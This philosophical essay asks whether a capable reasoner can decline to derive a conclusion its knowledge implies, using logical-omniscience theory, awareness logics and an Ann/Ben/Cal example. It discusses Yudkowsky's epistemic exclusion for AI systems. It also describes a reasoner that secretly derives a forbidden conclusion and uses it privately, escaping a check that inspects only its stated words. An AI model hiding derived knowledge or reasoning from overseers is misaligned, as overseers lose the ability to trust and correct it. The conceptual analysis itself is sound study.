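# Whether a capable reasoner can avoid deriving what its knowledge already implies

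## What it means for knowledge to imply more than has been worked out

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the name "undiscovered public knowledge" to conclusions that follow from published findings but that nobody has drawn. His best-known example dates from 1986. One body of medical articles reported that people who eat fish oil have thinner blood, platelets that clump less and blood vessels that constrict less readily. Another reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off blood flow to the fingers, tend to have thick blood, clumping platelets and vessels that constrict too easily. Swanson combined these findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

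Something similar happens inside a single mind. Someone who knows two facts may implicitly know a third that follows from them, without having worked it out. Logicians and philosophers have spent decades working out how to describe such a mind. A narrower question is whether a very capable reasoner could deliberately leave one particular conclusion underived and still reason well about everything near it. Swanson's case is a good baseline because nobody had drawn the conclusion, even though nobody was trying to avoid it.

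The articles on fish oil and the articles on Raynaud's did not cite each other, and no other article had cited them together. Swanson found the link by accident. A 2004 text-mining study, *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, used a program to list everything in the medical literature that shared intermediate links with Raynaud's. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of shared links and 1,512th by a statistical measure of how strongly terms are associated. This search was run much later, so it doesn't show what a reader faced in 1986, but it suggests that a systematic search would have taken a long time to reach fish oil.

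The proposal did fairly well when doctors tested it. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College ran a double-blind trial, published in full as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, exposed them to cold and timed how long blood kept flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease. Among the primary patients who had an attack at the start, cold failed to trigger one at a later visit in five of eleven on fish oil and one of nine on olive oil. These numbers are small, and later pooled results on supplements for Raynaud's showed no significant effect, so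 the medical question is less settled than the story usually suggests.

In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) took the first report of the trial as support for his main point, that separate literatures can together contain new knowledge. Cautious readers can accept most of that.

The trial is evidence about whether fish oil works, but the two literatures together would have pointed to fish oil even if the treatment had failed. Davies's *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* sorts undiscovered public knowledge into several forms, including a published refutation that no one has noticed and, as with fish oil, a conclusion that no one has drawn from two or more premises.

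### Explicit knowledge, implicit knowledge and omniscience

The usual terms for undrawn conclusions come from computer science. In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) distinguished the beliefs an agent actively holds from those that merely follow from them, in order to better describe what a computer's knowledge base contains. Applied to knowledge, the distinction is between *explicit knowledge*, which a reasoner has worked out and can use at once, and *implicit knowledge*, which follows from its explicit knowledge, whether or not the reasoner has worked it out.

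Logicians often model explicit knowledge as a list of sentences, and implicit knowledge as whatever is true in every situation that the agent's information leaves open. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, object that a list is too loose. It can include "Jones is horrendously late" without "Jones is late", but nobody can know the first without knowing the second. No inference is needed, because Jones's being late is part of what the thinker already knows. If they are right, a reasoner can leave a conclusion underived only when reaching it takes some work.

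A body of beliefs has *closure* when it contains everything it implies. The word comes from mathematics. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, defines a set as closed under a relation when its members stand in that relation only to other members. Epistemologists also use "closure" for a different claim, that someone who knows P, and believes Q because P deductively implies it, also knows Q. This second principle concerns people who have already made the inference and does not require anyone to make it.

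Jaakko Hintikka, the Finnish philosopher whose 1962 book shaped the modern logic of knowledge, built the stronger kind of closure into his framework. In it, an agent knows a statement exactly when it is true in every possible world compatible with what the agent knows. Write Kφ for "the agent knows φ", and suppose that Kφ holds and φ implies ψ. Then φ is true in all the compatible worlds, so ψ is too, and Kψ holds. The agent therefore knows every consequence of what it knows, and every truth of logic, however long the proof. This property is called *logical omniscience*, a term also used for the corresponding property of belief.

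Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, points out that in Hintikka's framework anybody who knew the standard axioms of arithmetic would know all the theorems. He connects the problem with an old puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about what anyone learns by deducing a conclusion that was already implicit in the premises. Swanson's readers learned of a treatment worth testing, which seems a good enough answer in practice, but Hintikka's framework doesn't allow for learning by deduction.

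No actual thinker knows everything its knowledge implies, so logical omniscience has to be an idealization, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker asked what kind. Physicists ignore friction because a description of motion without it is simpler and often nearly accurate. A logician might ignore the work of reasoning for the same reason. Stalnaker objected in 1991 that this work is too important to treat like friction. A logically omniscient agent has nothing left to compute, so a theory of such agents leaves out a large part of rationality.

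Another reason to idealize is to set a standard. On this view, people ought to believe what follows from their beliefs, and the model describes someone who fully succeeds. Dogramaci (2018) argues against this view in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*. He targets probabilism, the doctrine that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, which as usually formulated require certainty in every logical truth. He holds that no reading of "ideally rational" makes it defensible to demand logical omniscience, even of an ideally rational person.

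How to judge a reasoner with a deliberate gap depends on whether omniscience is a standard or only a simplification. If it is a standard, the gap is by definition a defect, and one the reasoner chose. If it is a simplification, the gap is something the model left out, and how much harm it does remains to be found. The second reading seems better and fits common sense, since a person who has never multiplied two particular nine-digit numbers has not reasoned badly.

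Logicians have since built systems that do not assume logical omniscience, the idea that a reasoner knows everything its knowledge implies. But dropping that assumption does not by itself explain how a reasoner could fail to derive one chosen conclusion while still deriving closely related ones.

### Ann, Ben and Cal

A very small case helps to keep the issues apart. A reasoner holds four facts:

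- Ann is older than Ben.
- Ben is older than Cal.
- Ann was born in 1950.
- Cal was born in 1960.

The *forbidden conclusion*, the statement that the reasoner is meant not to derive, is that Ann is older than Cal. The reasoner could derive it from their ages relative to Ben, which needs only the general rule that if x is older than y, and y is older than z, then x is older than z. It could also ignore Ben and compare Ann's and Cal's birth years. The conclusion must be true if the four facts are true, whereas fish oil was a plausible guess that needed a trial.

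A *neighbouring question* is a permitted question whose answer shares premises or concepts with the forbidden conclusion. One example is "When could Ben have been born?" Ben is younger than Ann, who was born in 1950, and older than Cal, who was born in 1960, so he was born between 1950 and 1960. Anyone who works out this range has used all four facts and come very close to concluding that Ann was born before Cal.

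Suppose the reasoner never states that Ann is older than Cal. This could have at least four explanations, and only one is the kind of avoidance this report is about.

The simplest reason a reasoner may not have reached a conclusion is that it lacks a premise. A reasoner that knows only Ann's birth year and that Ben is older than Cal cannot work out whether Ann is older than Cal, however long it thinks. Its knowledge doesn't imply an answer, so it has no derivation to avoid.

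A reasoner may also have every premise but not have combined them. Medicine was in this position before 1986, except that the premises were in articles by different people. A single reasoner might use the fact about Ann and Ben on one occasion and the fact about Ben and Cal on another, and never combine them.

A reasoner can also derive a result without believing it. Hawke and colleagues give the example of Beth, who knows one theorem because a trusted tutor told her of it, and believes a second because a trusted professor mistakenly told her it was true. When she proves that the two are inconsistent, she reasonably decides that the tutor may have been wrong and stops believing the first theorem, so she loses a piece of knowledge through inference. Similarly, a reasoner could see that its facts make Ann older than Cal, find this incredible, and reject one of the birth years. It would not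 believe the forbidden conclusion, but it would have had to derive it before rejecting it. Hawke and colleagues use Beth to argue that a person cannot always come to know by inference what follows from her knowledge. Implicit knowledge in Levesque's broad sense therefore includes what follows from a reasoner's knowledge, whether or not the reasoner would end up believing it.

Finally, the reasoner may have derived the conclusion and believe it, but keep it secret. It can then privately use the forbidden conclusion to answer every related question correctly, and someone who checks only whether it says "Ann is older than Cal" will not notice that it has drawn the conclusion.

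A reasoner shows *restraint* when it holds the premises for an inference but declines to draw it because of what it would conclude, rather than because of the time or computing power it would take. Leaving premises uncombined is too broad a criterion, because every reasoner does that with nearly all of its premises nearly all of the time. Time and computing power are limited, and most consequences are useless. For example, the four facts imply that Ann is older than Ben or the moon is made of cheese, but a sensible reasoner has no reason to derive that.

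One way to tell a restrained reasoner from one that has merely not got round to an inference is to vary the effort and the conclusion separately. If the inference is made easy and useful, say by offering a prize for listing the three people by age, the reasoner that had not got round to it will now draw it, and the restrained one will still decline. If the effort then stays the same but the names change, so that Dora is older than Ed and Ed is older than Flo, the restrained reasoner will promptly conclude that Dora is older than Flo, because nobody has forbidden that conclusion. A reasoner that fails here too has lost the rule about "older than" and is incapable of the inference. By this test, nobody in the fish-oil case showed restraint, since Swanson drew the conclusion once he had both sets of articles in front of him.

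### The dilemma

The case against restraint is that a reasoner good enough to answer related questions also seems good enough to reach the forbidden conclusion, and one that cannot reach it seems damaged.

In *Epistemic exclusion*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to build an AI system that neither models nor aims to model some chosen part of reality. His example was a system that predicts everything in the world very well except the contents of your basement. Most facts are linked to many others, including facts about the basement, since somebody bought the things in it, carried them down the stairs and pays to heat them. Yudkowsky expected that many simple designs would lead the system to construct something that was not technically a model of the basement but did the same job, because this would improve its other predictions.

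His other example is a very good mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is a prime number. The digits of 333 add up to 9, and any number whose digits add up to a multiple of 9 is divisible by 9, so the mathematician would have to ignore this familiar check whenever 333 came up. Asked to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), the mathematician would get 333, with its factor 3 already on the page. The mathematician would need a small exception for every way of finding the answer, and those ways use ordinary arithmetic.

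The example of Ann, Ben and Cal shows both sides of the difficulty and is small enough to check every step. If the reasoner says that Ben was born between 1950 and 1960, it has placed Ann's year before Cal's, which is the forbidden conclusion in different words. It might instead keep a private table with Ann in row one and Cal in row three, and consult it without putting the conclusion into a sentence. That table would be Yudkowsky's substitute for the basement. If the reasoner avoids both by losing the ability to compare dates, it will also fail on Dora, Ed and Flo, and on many other problems.

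The fish-oil case gives some reason to think the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Researchers on dietary oils and doctors who treated Raynaud's did competent work for years without drawing the conclusion that joined their fields. But they were separate groups, and their ordinary work did not require them to combine the two sets of findings. Answering the question about Ben's birth does require that kind of combination. The strength of the dilemma therefore depends on which neighbouring questions the reasoner has to answer, and how well.

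Yudkowsky acknowledged that people who want such an exclusion usually have a practical reason for it, and that a good enough exclusion might not require the reasoner to predict everything else perfectly while knowing nothing about the excluded thing. A reasoner that declined to say when Ben was born, but got everything else right, would lose only a little performance. The dilemma is strongest against a reasoner that is supposed to exclude something without losing any performance.

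## Whether drawing an inference is a choice

A thousand facts make 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. A reasoner that spent one second on each triple, looking for something that follows from it, would need more than five years, and by then it would have new conclusions to combine with the old facts. Every reasoner therefore leaves nearly all combinations untried. This is a starting point for arguing that a capable mind could leave one chosen conclusion underived, since reasoners normally leave things underived.

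### Why every reasoner has to select

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that logic describes what follows from what, and that this alone doesn't tell anyone what to believe. Someone who believes P, and believes that if P then Q, might accept Q, give up P because Q seems absurd, or do nothing because they don't care about Q. Harman also proposed a principle of clutter avoidance, that people should not fill their minds with trivialities. The belief that Ann is older than Ben implies endless consequences like "Ann is older than Ben or the moon is made of cheese", and storing them would use up memory and attention. In his view, people should add a conclusion to their beliefs only if they have some interest in whether it is true.

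Jane Friedman's *Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology* (2018) draws the stronger conclusion that what a person ought to believe depends on what the person cares about as well as on the evidence, if Harman is right. Her later paper *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020) gives the example of someone who stands in the street to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. This person could easily learn other things by looking around, but would lose count by doing so. Good inquiry therefore involves passing up knowledge that would be easy to gain.

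In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak argued that to be credited with beliefs, an agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful given what it wants. An agent that made none of them would hardly have beliefs, and requiring all of them would rule out every human being. The condition doesn't require any particular inference, so failing to make one does not make an agent irrational.

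Cherniak also estimated how much computation full logical competence would require. To check by truth table whether a set of beliefs is consistent, a computer must check every combination of true and false, and each additional independent proposition doubles the number of combinations. He calculated that even a computer that checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton could not finish the table for 138 propositions in twenty billion years.

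The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), argued that growth of this kind explains much of why nobody is logically omniscient. With the truth-table method, a computer a million times faster than Cherniak's could handle only about twenty more propositions. Even a very powerful mind would be far from logically omniscient unless it had a much better method.

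Real programs have better methods, and they often settle practical problems with many thousands of propositions, because those problems tend to have a structure that a program can exploit. The theoretical limits also rest partly on conjectures, and one of these, the exponential-time hypothesis, was disproved in October 2026. Some beliefs imply a conclusion if the beliefs and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true together. A standard version of the problem of checking this is 3-SAT, in which a program has to satisfy a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three statements holds", where a statement may be a negation. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero.

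OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. Two other researchers had already posted simpler versions, and a month later Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an even simpler one.

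This changes less than it might seem to. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows as n log log n / √(log n), which is only slightly slower than n. For a million variables, with logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it is about 0.97n. The real constant could make that figure much higher or lower. According to Computational Complexity, the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman. The P versus NP question, whether every problem with easily checked answers also has an efficient method of solution, was still open in December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026). A practical algorithm showing that P equals NP would badly weaken Aaronson's argument for simple propositional reasoning. It would not affect richer logics, for which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm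 can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows.

A reasoner could respond by limiting its effort, but it may have no efficient way to find out in advance which conclusions a given limit would still expose it to. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, studied reasoners that may split a problem into cases only a certain number of times. Someone who knows that Sally's father is either Frank or Fred, and that whichever man is her father is rich, needs one split to conclude that Frank or Fred is rich. If the number of splits is fixed, a program can efficiently determine whether the reasoner can reach a given conclusion. If the number is part of the problem, the task becomes PSPACE-complete, because the program has to find the best way to use the few splits allowed. Computer scientists generally believe that this is harder than propositional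 reasoning with no limit.

### Selecting by what the conclusion would be

All of this shows that reasoners select, but the arguments so far are about expense and boredom, and restraint is about the conclusion itself.

If the four facts about Ann, Ben and Cal are stored among 996 others that don't mention them, exactly two of the 499,500 possible pairs (the two comparisons with Ben, and the two birth years) yield the forbidden conclusion. A reasoner that tried pairs in random order would go through about 166,500 on average before finding one of these. But when somebody asks, "Who is older, Ann or Cal?", the reasoner looks up the two facts that mention Ann and the two that mention Cal, and tries each fact about Ann with each fact about Cal. There are only four such pairs, and two of them yield the answer.

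A direct question gives a blind search a goal, so a conclusion that would take years to stumble on can take almost no effort to confirm. Formal measures of effort often presuppose such a question. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, grade a belief by how much effort an agent would need to confirm it "upon being queried". Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, likewise models the effort an agent's inferences take as she carries out a given task using a strategy she has chosen.

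A related question can have much the same effect. To work out when Ben could have been born, the reasoner has to retrieve all four facts, even though nobody has asked whether Ann or Cal is older.

A restrained reasoner can't use the usual excuses for not drawing an inference, which are that it would take too much effort or that the conclusion would be clutter. The inference takes almost no effort, and the conclusion is unlikely to be clutter, since people rarely forbid a conclusion that doesn't matter. Friedman's window counter ignores the rest of the street because looking at it would spoil the count, and is free to look afterwards. But a restrained reasoner has to avoid drawing the conclusion even when it would help with the current task.

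Still, some selection by content is clearly possible. People can choose what to think about by subject, because they can know what a question is about before they know its answer. A reasoner could follow a rule against comparing Ann's age with Cal's without ever learning who is older. The rule would work whenever the reasoner would otherwise have to search for the answer deliberately. It would be much less effective when a permitted task brings the premises together anyway.

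A reasoner also can't count for long on inferences taking too much computation to draw. A newly proved theorem is something mathematicians already knew implicitly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, mostly the work of an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported, and the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the total price of the tokens needed to find an earlier batch of ten results at roughly $2,000.

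Checking has gone more slowly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* noted. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, worried about the unchecked majority. He expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

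Even when a proof is written in Lean, people still have to check that the code matches the written paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that it did not for a different OpenAI result, the September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. Hansen thought the code probably did contain a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported. Some of the 722 manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If that proof is sound, a machine has drawn the consequence, but it is not yet explicit knowledge for the colleague.

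The manuscripts are decent evidence that machines can now quickly work out some long-neglected consequences, but poor evidence of exactly how many. The model is also far from omniscient, since by OpenAI's own account it failed on thousands of problems. Most of the search seems to have been goal-directed, with people supplying the questions, although Infobae reported that several mathematicians suspected the model had come up with some of the more obscure ones itself.

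Experts are also bad at judging how hard an underived conclusion is to reach. Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, and that the Lean community verified the proof. Five weeks earlier, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested that a proof might take until 2050. Anyone who counts on a conclusion staying underived because it would take too much work to derive is relying on estimates like Tao's.

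### Whether thinkers decide what to infer

Suppose a reasoner has the premises in mind together and the last step takes little effort. Whether it can still decline to draw the conclusion depends on whether inferring is something it does or something that happens to it.

Paul Boghossian takes the first view in *What is inference?* (2014). His example is a person who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian argues that it isn't enough for one belief to cause another. The thinker must also take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that, which he calls the taking condition. This condition separates inference from association, as when the thought of rain reminds someone of a lost umbrella.

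The condition faces a difficulty that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is just one more belief, the thinker seems to need another inference to get from that belief to the conclusion, and so on forever. Boghossian responds by treating inference as following a rule, and he concedes that rule-following may have to remain unexplained.

Even if he is right, this gives a reasoner only limited room to hold back. Once it takes the two comparisons with Ben to support "Ann is older than Cal", it has already formed the thought it was meant to avoid and seen that its own beliefs support it, so it can only withhold assent.

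Galen Strawson doubts that thinkers do even that much. In *Mental Ballistics* (2003) he argues that the active part of thinking is small and mostly comes at the beginning. People set their minds to a problem, bring them back when they wander, and otherwise wait to see what comes. A thinker seems unable to choose a particular thought in advance, since choosing it would mean already thinking it. If this is how thinking works, the reasoner can decide whether to think about this family's ages, but has little control over what then occurs to it.

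Pamela Hieronymi argues in *Controlling Attitudes* (2006) that to believe something is to have settled a question, and that people settle questions by considerations they take to bear on them. Someone offered a large sum to believe that Cal is older than Ann has a good reason to want the belief but no reason to think it true, so they can't simply adopt it. They can still manage their beliefs indirectly, for example by choosing what to read.

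Her distinction seems to me the most useful of the three for judging restraint, because it explains what a prohibition can and can't do.

A ban on comparing Ann and Cal has no bearing on which of them is older, so a reasoner can't use it to work that out. The ban can only be a reason to prevent the reasoning, by keeping the premises apart or avoiding the subject.

### Experiments on automatic deduction

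Psychologists have tried to measure how automatic the last step is. In *On-line Evidence for Elaborative Logical Inferences in Text* (1995), R. Brooke Lea gave people short stories containing the premises of a simple inference, such as "if p then q" followed by "p". The stories never stated the conclusion, and readers didn't need it to follow the plot. Lea then timed their responses to a word related to the conclusion. They responded faster when the premises implied the conclusion than when those in a similar story did not, which suggests that they had drawn it while reading, without being asked.

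This happens only if the reader has the premises in mind together. In *Accessing Distant Premise Information* (2005), Lea, Mulligan and Walton separated the premises with several sentences of other material and found that readers could still combine them when a cue in the text reminded them of the earlier one. A neighbouring question may well act as such a cue.

In *Deduction without awareness* (2012), Carlo Reverberi and colleagues showed people two premises about numbers, the second so briefly that it was meant to be undetectable. Participants then judged whether a target number was odd or even. With premises of the form "if p then q" and "p", they judged the target faster when it matched the conclusion, even when they reported no awareness of the second premise. Some participants could detect something about the hidden premise when told to attend to it, so the researchers ran a further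 experiment and found the effect in people who could not.

Across four experiments, this was the only form of inference that produced the effect. "P or q" with "not p" did not, and neither did relations such as "a before b". "Older than" works like "before", so the two age comparisons about Ann, Ben and Cal may not combine by themselves as readily as a conditional and its first half. But the null result is only weak evidence that a reasoner can hold back an inference, because one premise in the experiments was almost invisible, while a reasoner answering a question about Ben can see both clearly.

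Both kinds of experiment also stop short of measuring belief, because a faster response shows only that a word or number had become more active in the mind. Reading "if there is a 3, there is an 8" might simply set up an association from 3 to 8. Reverberi and colleagues found no effect for invalid inferences, including those that run the conditional backwards, from 8 to 3. This counts against a two-way association but not a one-way one. All the participants were people, and a reasoner built differently might have different automatic steps, or fewer.

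A reasoner can most plausibly decline the long inferences that it has to search for. It has many chances to stop during a proof that takes three hours of computation, and if it never takes up the question, it may never reach the answer. But such a proof is itself a chain of obvious steps, which is a problem for any logic that tries to draw the line by difficulty. When a single obvious step follows from premises held in mind together, the reasoner may have no chance to refuse it. If the thought does arrive, the reasoner would have to suppress it, which is a separate and harder task. For Ann and Cal, then, a reasoner's best chance is to keep the two comparisons with Ben, and the two birth years, from ever being in mind at the same time, and the question about Ben's birth makes that difficult.

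## Logics of reasoners who do not draw every conclusion

In Hintikka's framework, where every reasoner is logically omniscient, no reasoner can know the four facts about Ann, Ben and Cal without also knowing that Ann is older than Cal. The framework represents a reasoner's knowledge by the possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, that the reasoner has not ruled out. Leaving aside birth years and ties, there are six worlds, one for each order of the three people from oldest to youngest. Learning that Ann is older than Ben rules out three of them, and learning that Ben is older than Cal rules out two more. The order in the remaining world is Ann, Ben, Cal, so the reasoner knows that Ann is older than Cal.

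Suppose a reasoner learns two facts that together leave only one possible world, and draws no inference from them. If knowledge is represented as a set of possible worlds, the set containing that one world represents both the two facts alone and the two facts plus their conclusion, so the model cannot represent a reasoner who knows the facts but not the conclusion. Solaki (2017) notes in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* that this would make many games pointless, because whenever the position on the board settles a winning strategy, every player who can see the board would already know it.

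*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares four ways to model a reasoner that doesn't know everything its knowledge implies. The crudest attaches a list of sentences to each world and counts the reasoner as knowing whatever is on the list. The others add a test of awareness, define knowledge by an algorithm, or allow worlds where logic fails. All four are equally flexible in one sense, because for any finite set of sentences, each approach has a model of a reasoner that knows exactly those sentences. The set could contain the four facts and the rule connecting them but omit the conclusion.

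The proof for awareness relies on an odd reasoner that considers no world possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds it considers, so the list alone determines what it knows. Halpern and Pucella therefore also work out what changes when a reasoner must consider at least one world possible. This rules out contradictory lists but still allows the list for Ann, Ben and Cal, even if everything known must also be true.

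It is therefore consistent for a reasoner to know the premises and the rule without knowing the conclusion. But consistency doesn't show that such a reasoner could be capable, because the same mathematics also allows reasoners that nobody would call capable. For example, it allows one that knows Ann was born in 1950 and knows Cal was born in 1960, but doesn't know that both are true.

### Awareness by list and awareness by concept

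Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed awareness logic in 1988. Each reasoner has, besides its worlds, a set of sentences it is aware of. To know a sentence explicitly, the reasoner must both know it implicitly and be aware of it. With I for implicit knowledge, A for awareness and E for explicit knowledge, the definition is:

Eφ holds exactly when Iφ and Aφ both hold.

In the most permissive version, the awareness set can be any list of sentences, so a modeller can leave out "Ann is older than Cal" and keep everything else. The reasoner then still knows that conclusion implicitly but no longer explicitly, and it can compare Dora with Flo as well as before.

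Omitting one sentence from the list is not enough, however. "Cal is younger than Ann", "Ann was born before Cal" and "It is false that Ann is not older than Cal" are all true in the same worlds. If any of these stays on the list, the reasoner explicitly knows the conclusion in other words. To prevent this, someone who already understands the conclusion has to find and remove every such sentence.

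The logic also doesn't explain why these sentences are missing. Halpern and Pucella insist that anyone who uses an awareness model must explain where the awareness set comes from. Hawke and colleagues similarly complain that restrictions on what any list may contain tend to look ad hoc. An ordinary limited reasoner might lack a sentence for a good reason, such as the sentence being too long to take in or its subject being unfamiliar, but neither reason applies to a five-word sentence made of words the reasoner uses all the time.

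Economists usually prefer a version that explains why a reasoner is unaware of some sentences. Sentences are built from basic parts, and the reasoner is unaware of exactly those sentences that contain a part it is unaware of. Halpern and Pucella give the example of someone thinking about the possible outcomes of an attack on Iraq. If this person has never thought of a particular outcome, they can't consider it possible, and they can't know that it won't happen.

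Suppose the building blocks are the names and the relation "older than". A reasoner unaware of Cal cannot form the forbidden conclusion, but it also loses "Ben is older than Cal" and "Cal was born in 1960". It can then say only that Ben was born no earlier than 1950. Removing Cal works much as deleting premises does, by leaving less to reason from. Removing Ben fails because the two birth years still give the answer. Removing "older than" also fails, because the reasoner can still tell that Ann was born before Cal.

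In the simplest logics the building blocks are whole sentences, so a modeller could make "Ann is older than Cal" a block and remove only that, leaving the four facts in place. But a reasoner that has both names and the relation can form this sentence as easily as any other, so the modeller is again removing sentences from a list by hand.

Recent work on ignorance faces the same choice. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) count a reasoner as ignorant of whether something is so if it doesn't grasp the topic or if the answer differs among the worlds it considers possible. They adapt an example of Stalnaker's about William III of England, who knew that England could avoid war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and it either can or cannot avoid nuclear war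 with France". William knew the first was true but was ignorant of whether the second was, because he could not grasp the part about nuclear war. Under this definition, a reasoner can be ignorant even of a truth of logic.

William really was ignorant, but he couldn't have declined to think about nuclear war, because he had no concept of it. A reasoner that knows the four facts does grasp the topic of Ann's and Cal's ages, and Ann is older in every world it considers possible. By Kubyshkina and Petrolo's definition, then, it isn't ignorant of the forbidden conclusion. A modeller could give that conclusion a special topic that the reasoner doesn't grasp, but it is hard to say what the topic would be.

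### When the question supplies the awareness

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) illustrates another flaw in the 1988 definition with a geometry exam that asks, "Is angle x 30 degrees?" One student is aware of all three facts about triangles that the proof needs. The other is unaware that an exterior angle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it, so she gets stuck halfway through the proof.

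She has learned that fact, however, so she still knows it implicitly. She also implicitly knows the size of angle x, which follows from it and the other facts. The exam question has made her aware of the sentence "Angle x is 30 degrees", so she meets both conditions for explicit knowledge. By the definition, she explicitly knows an answer that she cannot work out, because the definition requires her to be aware of the conclusion but not of the premises she would need to reach it.

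This is a problem for restraint by omission, because if someone merely asks, "Is Ann older than Cal?", the reasoner becomes aware of the missing sentence and immediately knows that it is true, without thinking about Ben or anyone's birth year.

Kubono and Tojo fix this by treating two worlds as indistinguishable to a reasoner if they differ only in matters it is unaware of. The second student can't tell the actual world from one in which the step she overlooks is false, and in that other world she couldn't rule out a different size for angle x. Explicit knowledge must now hold in every world she can reach this way, so she doesn't know the answer. Kubono and Tojo prove that their logic can express everything the older one can, and more.

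With this repair, a reasoner can consider a question about Ann and Cal without automatically knowing the answer, as long as it is unaware of at least one fact from each pair, for example both of the facts about Cal. That resembles a mind that recalls its beliefs only in answer to certain questions. But the question about Ben's birth brings all four facts to mind, and Kubono and Tojo deliberately leave out how awareness changes as a reasoner thinks. They describe what it knows once it has finished thinking.

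### Algorithms and impossible worlds

Algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced in 1994, comes closer to describing a mechanism. The reasoner has an algorithm that takes in a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and it knows the sentences for which the algorithm returns "Yes". The algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only for sentences true in every world the reasoner considers possible, and "No" only for sentences false in at least one of those worlds, though it may return "?" for any sentence.

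A restrained reasoner could use an ordinary algorithm, except that it returns "?" for "Ann is older than Cal". It can't return "No" for that sentence, because the sentence isn't false in any of the remaining worlds.

Halpern and Pucella describe a two-part algorithm that would suit this purpose. The first part checks whether the reasoner is aware of a sentence. The second part checks whether the sentence is true, and runs only if the reasoner is aware of it, so the reasoner would never compute the forbidden answer. However, the first part would have to recognise "Was Cal born after Ann?" as the same question reworded. It would also have to handle "When could Ben have been born?", which mentions neither Ann nor Cal.

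The algorithms that logicians study have more general limits. In one of Halpern and Pucella's examples, an eavesdropper can take intercepted messages apart and decrypt them if it has the key, but it cannot break a code. When it can't read a message, that is because it lacks the key, and the same limit applies to every message.

Kurt Konolige's deduction model of belief (1986) is similar. The reasoner starts with some sentences and believes whatever it can derive from them by a fixed set of rules, which may be incomplete. A modeller could keep this reasoner from the forbidden conclusion by removing the rule for "older than" and the rule for comparing dates. But then it could not draw such conclusions about Dora, Ed and Flo either, so it would fail the test that separates restraint from incapacity.

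The fourth approach, which Halpern and Pucella trace to Veikko Rantala (1982), keeps the rules unchanged and adds impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail. In one such world, Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cal, but Ann is not older than Cal. A reasoner that considers this world possible doesn't know that Ann is older than Cal, because that isn't true in every world it considers possible.

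The difference between awareness and impossible worlds matters more once the models include probabilities. In the awareness models, a sentence's probability is the total probability of the worlds where it is true, whether or not the reasoner is aware of it. "Ann is older than Cal" is true in all the worlds that remain, so its probability is 1. A reasoner that used these probabilities to place bets would stake anything on this conclusion, even though in the model it has not drawn it. Impossible worlds allow a lower probability, but then the probabilities of a sentence and its denial no longer have to add up to 1.

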